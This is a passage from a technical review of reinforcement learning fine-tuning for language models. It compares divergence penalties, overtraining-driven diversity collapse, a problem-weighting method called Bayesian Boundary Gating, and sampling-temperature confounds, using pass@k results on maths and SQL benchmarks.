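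Two of these results go beyond a trade-off. The model with alpha at 0.999 generally did better than GRPO whatever the number of attempts, and the model at 0.25 did better than GRPO with a reverse KL penalty. But GRPO with the penalty was tested at only one coefficient, 0.1. It behaved much like the model at 0.25, improving fewer problems than plain GRPO but losing very few hard ones. Testing other coefficients would show whether changing alpha gives results that an ordinary KL penalty can't.

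Kruszewski and colleagues trained every method for 200 updates with 512 sampled proofs each. This equalizes computation but not how much each model learned, and a model that learns more slowly will keep more of the starting model's broad coverage. They acknowledge that either training dynamics or a limited model could produce the differences. They suggest gradually raising alpha during training to separate the two explanations, but leave that for later work.

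The low-alpha runs also don't exactly minimize the divergence they are labeled with, because the method caps the pseudo-reward at 10 to keep training stable. At an alpha of 0.25, the cap applies once a proof is about 24 times rarer under the policy than under the target, so a proof that is 1,000 times too rare gets no stronger correction than one that is 24 times too rare.

### Overtraining as another explanation

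Training for too long can by itself reduce a model's coverage. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs without a KL penalty. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Someone comparing only the final models would attribute that drop to the training objective, although stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided it.

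They trace the loss to problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is almost 100%. Further training can't raise that score but still makes the model favor the solutions it samples most often. During the run, the share of training problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64%.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained separate models on problems grouped by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder tests, and training on problems with more successes lowered it.

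They then tried stopping early, skipping easy problems, and a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by how much a higher success rate is expected to improve pass@16. Their formula gives a problem a weight of 6.0 if none of eight attempts succeed, 2.1 if one does, 0.66 if two do and 0.19 if three do. The method skips problems with four or more successes. All the trained models in the table also learned less from correct attempts, which had a weight of 0.3, than from wrong ones.

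| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| 10 epochs | 37.3 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 78.3 |
| 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| 20 epochs, skipping problems solved 6 or more times in 8 | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| 20 epochs with BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

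Early stopping moves the model along the trade-off, lowering pass@1 and raising pass@256. BBG improves part of that trade-off, because it beats the epoch-5 model on both measures in both tests. It does so without a divergence penalty, so a better choice of training problems can improve the trade-off by itself. Chen and colleagues used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, and they caution that diversity loss probably has other causes too.

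Chen and colleagues attribute lost coverage to easy problems, which matters for *The Choice of Divergence* because its forward KL and Jensen–Shannon models earned no reward on such problems. These models could earn reward on only 6,710 of the 8,958 training problems. All the SQL runs lasted four epochs, so the two methods may have made about a quarter fewer reward updates than reverse KL, with the missing updates all on easy problems. Li and colleagues also show that reverse KL's pass@8 on Spider declined as training continued, so its disadvantage there depends partly on when training stopped.

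The Jensen–Shannon run with a coefficient of 0.01 roughly shows the effect of the split alone, because such a small coefficient has little effect. On Spider, DAPO had a pass@16 of 76.7, this run had 80.8, and the run with a coefficient of 0.2 had 84.1. A little over half of the gain over DAPO therefore came with the split, and the rest with the stronger penalty. On Bird, the split didn't help, with a pass@16 of 68.1 against DAPO's 69.0, but the stronger penalty raised it to 72.4. The penalty therefore seems to have its own benefit, though a reverse KL penalty on the same easy problems might provide some of that benefit.

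Sampling temperature is the other missing control. Li and colleagues tested their SQL models at 1.0 and their mathematics models at 0.6. Chen and colleagues used 0.6, and the Lean frontier was measured at 1.0. In the SPL study, raising the temperature of an ordinary DPO model from 1.0 to 1.1 increased pass@128 on hard problems by 2.6 points on MATH and 5.3 on GSM8K. These gains required no training and are as large as many of the gaps between divergences in these experiments.
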